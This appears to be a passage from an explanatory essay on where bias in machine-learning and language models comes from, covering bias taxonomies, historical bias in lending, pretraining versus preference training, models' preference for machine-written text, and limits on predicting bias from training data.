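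Bias can also enter after the prediction. Hellström and colleagues describe "uncertainty bias", which can arise when a bank acts only on confident predictions. Suppose that in each of two groups, 90% of applicants with a certain credit record repay their loans. The model has many examples from the larger group and estimates 90%. It has few from the smaller group, so it estimates 80% for them, which is nearer the average for all applicants. If the bank requires 85%, it accepts everyone with that record in the larger group and nobody with it in the smaller one. This need not be selection bias, because the smaller group may make up just as small a share of the target population. The bank could avoid the problem by reviewing uncertain cases by hand.

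Elsafoury and Abercrombie argue that the sources in the pipeline themselves come from five failings in how people develop and use the technology: a lack of context, creativity, accountability, diversity and public awareness. For example, they attribute selection bias partly to research teams whose members come mostly from privileged backgrounds and do not notice who is missing from the data. They conclude that the only way to fix bias is to address the social problems behind it.

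This may explain why the same faults recur, but it is less useful for diagnosing a particular model. Elsafoury and Abercrombie trace both selection bias and research design bias to a lack of context, so identifying this would not tell a developer whether to collect more data or study a different language. Their conclusion is also too strong, because the manufacturer of the health-risk tool removed most of the measured disparity by changing the label, without first removing the inequalities that had made cost a poor proxy for illness.

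Hellström and colleagues conclude that a fault in the pipeline may or may not make the finished model biased, and can sometimes be beneficial. For instance, deliberately collecting extra examples from a small group makes a sample unrepresentative but can reduce the model's errors for that group.

### Accurate data about an unjust world

Suppose a town's employers refused for decades to give well-paid jobs to people from one district. The practice has ended, but residents still have lower savings, and 20% of borrowers there default, compared with 10% elsewhere. A lender has complete and accurate records of every loan, and its model predicts these same default rates.

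If the lender's ideal is the actual rates, the model has no outcome disparity. If the ideal is 10% for both groups, there is a disparity, but it is hard to attribute to any of the four sources. The sample is complete, the model uses no text, and the gap in its predictions is no wider than in the data. The formula for label bias fits, because the recorded rate of 20% departs from the ideal of 10%. But Shah and colleagues describe label bias as the result of erroneous labels, and every label here is correct. Retraining annotators, one of the remedies they suggest for label bias, would not reduce the disparity.

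Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias, which can arise even when data is "perfectly measured and sampled", and Hellström and colleagues use the same term. It would also count as systemic bias in the NIST scheme, and Elsafoury and Abercrombie could call it a lack of historical context. Hovy and Prabhumoye adopt Shah and colleagues' definition of bias, so their list has the same difficulty unless one stretches "research design" to include the decision to predict defaults at all.

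The four sources account for an injustice better when it reaches the model through language. Suresh and Guttag illustrate historical bias with word embeddings, citing a study by Nikhil Garg and others, who found that embeddings trained on text from a particular decade reflected that decade's stereotypes. This is semantic bias, which Shah and colleagues define by whether associations are ideal, not whether they are accurate. Shah and colleagues designed their taxonomy for language technology, where the missing category is therefore less of a problem than in lending or medicine.

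The lender still has to decide what to do about the problem. If it changed the model to predict 10% for everyone, it would make more loans that borrowers could not repay, which could leave the district worse off. It could instead keep the accurate predictions and use them differently, for example by offering smaller repayments over a longer period. The ideal distribution of decisions can differ from the ideal distribution of predictions, and a developer who writes down only one may confuse the two.

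### Pretraining, preference training and prompting

A conventional classifier has one set of labels and usually one purpose. A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers then train it on example instructions with answers and on people's preferences, and users direct it with prompts. An analyst can check each stage separately for the four sources of bias.

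| Stage | Selection bias | Label bias | Textual bias | Over-amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | some groups write little of the text | no separate labels | the text contains stereotypes | common associations become more common in the output |
| Preference training | annotators or their prompts are unrepresentative | annotators undervalue some answers | the reward model misjudges a dialect | a slight preference becomes a consistent one |
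| Prompting | no training data | no training labels | a name or dialect in the prompt triggers an association | wording or settings widen a difference |

In pretraining, label bias and semantic bias are no longer distinct. After "The nurse said that", the label is whichever word came next in the original text. If that word is usually "she", the labels record the text accurately but also create the stereotype in the representation. With no annotator to retrain, developers can only change the text or try to correct the model later.

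It also matters which stage of training introduced a bias, and there is evidence that many biases begin in pretraining. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) followed models through training and found that social biases appeared early in pretraining, levelled off, and changed little in later stages. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) studied cognitive biases, such as judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The researchers swapped instruction data between two pretrained models and found that models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. Later training still increased T5's biases, and it increased some of OLMo's while reducing others.

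Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, found larger differences between training stages. They asked 77 models to complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models with only pretraining favoured their own group and disparaged others, but only some of those with further training did. This need not contradict the finding that biases level off, because Hu and colleagues examined what models write, while the tests in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* look for stereotyped associations. As with dialect prejudice, later training may change what a model writes about groups more than it changes the underlying associations.

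Prompting fits the taxonomy least well, because a prompt can change a bias without any change to the model or its data. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that when Google's Gemma 3 improved people's social media posts on disputed topics, it made the opinions in them more favourable on every topic except atheism. On abortion, the shift weakened and eventually reversed as the researchers made the text at the start of the prompt more conservative. Shah and colleagues' definition allows for this, since it treats bias as a property of a model in a particular application, but their list of origins leaves it out because all four lie in the data, the representation or the fitting process.

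The models' answers about a topic were also a poor guide to their bias. Their answers about atheism were positive, but they tended to make other people's posts less favourable to it. A developer who tests a model by asking it about a topic could therefore get the direction of the bias wrong.

The ideal distribution for a general-purpose model depends on how it is used. A user may ask for a story about a typical programming team in 1985, a poster to attract girls to computing, or a random sample of today's programmers. The same share of women cannot be right for all three. Because the developer does not know in advance how the model will be used, they cannot judge whether it is biased in general against a single ideal distribution. Businesses that build products on the model are better able to choose an ideal distribution, but they usually cannot change the model's training.

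### Models that prefer machine-written text

In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue that some biases of language models are absent from their training data. If so, perhaps none of the four sources applies to those biases. Their first example is that models prefer text written by language models, a preference they consider "unlikely to be traceable" to training data.

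They cite Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), whose paper *AI–AI bias* makes a weaker claim. Laurito and colleagues gave five models pairs of descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a language model. The models saw each pair in both orders and chose one description each time. Thirteen research assistants made similar choices without knowing who had written what. The table shows how often people and models chose the machine-written version.

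| Writer and item | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, products | 36% | 89% |
| GPT-4, papers | 61% | 78% |
| GPT-4, films | 58% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, products | 29% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5, papers | 49% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5, films | 57% | 56% |

The large gap for products is unlikely to be due to chance, but only six people judged each type of item, so the smaller gaps are less certain. The human judgments are a check on quality, because if the machine-written descriptions were simply better, people should prefer them too. This assumes the research assistants were good judges.

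The study does not establish why models prefer machine-written prose. Laurito and colleagues suggest that human writing sometimes contains signs of a marginalised identity, which would make the preference a familiar social bias. They also suggest that models may respond to something peculiar to machine-written prose, and they expect that both factors contribute.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the same data to see whether models favour their own writing over other models' writing. When choosing between a model's product description and a human one, models chose their own 78.8% of the time and another model's 77.5% of the time. Across all three types of item, the advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The reanalysis would very probably have detected an advantage of 5 points, but could easily have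 missed one of 2. Most of the preference for model-written text is therefore shared across models.

A shared preference for machine-written text could come from the models' training data. Żatuchin cites a finding by Koki Wataoka and others that models give higher scores to text they can predict easily, whoever wrote it. Pretraining determines which text is easy to predict, and this probably includes text from other language models. Preference training could also teach several models to favour the same polished style. The training data need not contain any statement that machines write better than people, just as a collection of photographs need not contain the statement that cooks are women. Marin-Llobet and colleagues may be right that no such preference exists in the data, but the data could still have caused the models' preference.

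The preference matters for predictive bias if it treats groups of people differently. An applicant who cannot afford a good language model, or does not want to use one, may lose to an equally qualified applicant who uses one. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of avoiding this disadvantage a "gate tax". *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) studies hiring in which applicants use language models to write and employers use them to evaluate.

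Marin-Llobet and colleagues' other example is better evidence of a bias with no origin in the training data. Addison Wu and others had models select people from invented groups and controlled how good the candidates were. The models still developed biases towards some groups. A few early results can cause this. Suppose candidates from two invented groups succeed half the time, and a model's first choice from one group succeeds while its first choice from the other fails. If the model then chooses only from the successful group, it will never collect the evidence that the groups are equal. The training data contain nothing about either group, but the model's own choices have produced an unrepresentative sample, as police patrols can. This is a kind of selection bias that arises during use.

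The layout of a prompt can also create a disparity. In Laurito and colleagues' product test, Llama 3.1 chose the description that came first 73% of the time. If an employer gave such a model pairs of applicants in alphabetical order, it would favour those with surnames early in the alphabet, which could favour some ethnic groups because surnames differ between them. The training data may explain why the model tends to choose the first option, but the disparity between groups would come from the order of the names. Randomising that order would remove the disparity without retraining.

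### Predicting a model's bias from its data

Even when data is the cause, developers cannot tell how much to change just from finding the source. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), Biderman, Khan and colleagues argue that researchers still cannot predict a model's bias from its training data. They contrast this with pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which developers can forecast fairly accurately from a model's size and computing budget. Fairness researchers mostly measure bias after training and then try one correction after another.

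Biderman and colleagues consider a developer who wants an image generator to show women in each profession as often as US employment statistics do, and ask what share of the training images should show women. The studies of amplification found that using the target share itself is not enough, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that achieves the aim.

The idealised classifier in the section on over-amplification shows why the answer is not obvious. Suppose 70% of the people in a set of photographs are women, and the developer wants the classifier to label 70% of the people as women. If the clues are moderately clear, a classifier trained on 70% women labels 83% as women. To get 70%, the developer would have to train it on about 59% women, or about 64% if the clues are strong. One can calculate these shares only because the example assumes a simple classifier and a known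 strength of clues. Nobody knows the formula for a real image generator.

Language models add more unknowns. Biderman and colleagues note that each stage of training could amplify, preserve or reduce a bias. Developers also increasingly train on text written by other models, which could compound biases or make them harder to detect. *AI biases as asymmetries* (2025) similarly notes that the size and variety of the original web text make imbalances harder to measure than in a conventional dataset.

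Developers therefore often correct the output instead. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them. Biderman and colleagues criticise this for leaving the underlying bias in place. They are right about the model, but users did get more varied images, and a company that cannot predict what retraining would do may have no other correction available.

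Their position is strongest for exact predictions. Researchers have sometimes diagnosed the source of a bias and correctly predicted the direction of a change. For example, adding recordings of African American English reduced a speech recogniser's disparity, and replacing cost with illness as a label increased the number of Black patients selected for extra care. But the researchers had no theory that could have predicted the size of either improvement.

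Such a theory would need experiments that change one part of training at a time. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* includes two comparisons of this kind. One uses 25 models with a billion parameters each, trained with the same settings on different mixes of text. The other uses ten versions of a smaller model that differ only in the random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training. To the extent that models trained on identical text end up with different biases, even complete knowledge of the text would not be enough to predict them.
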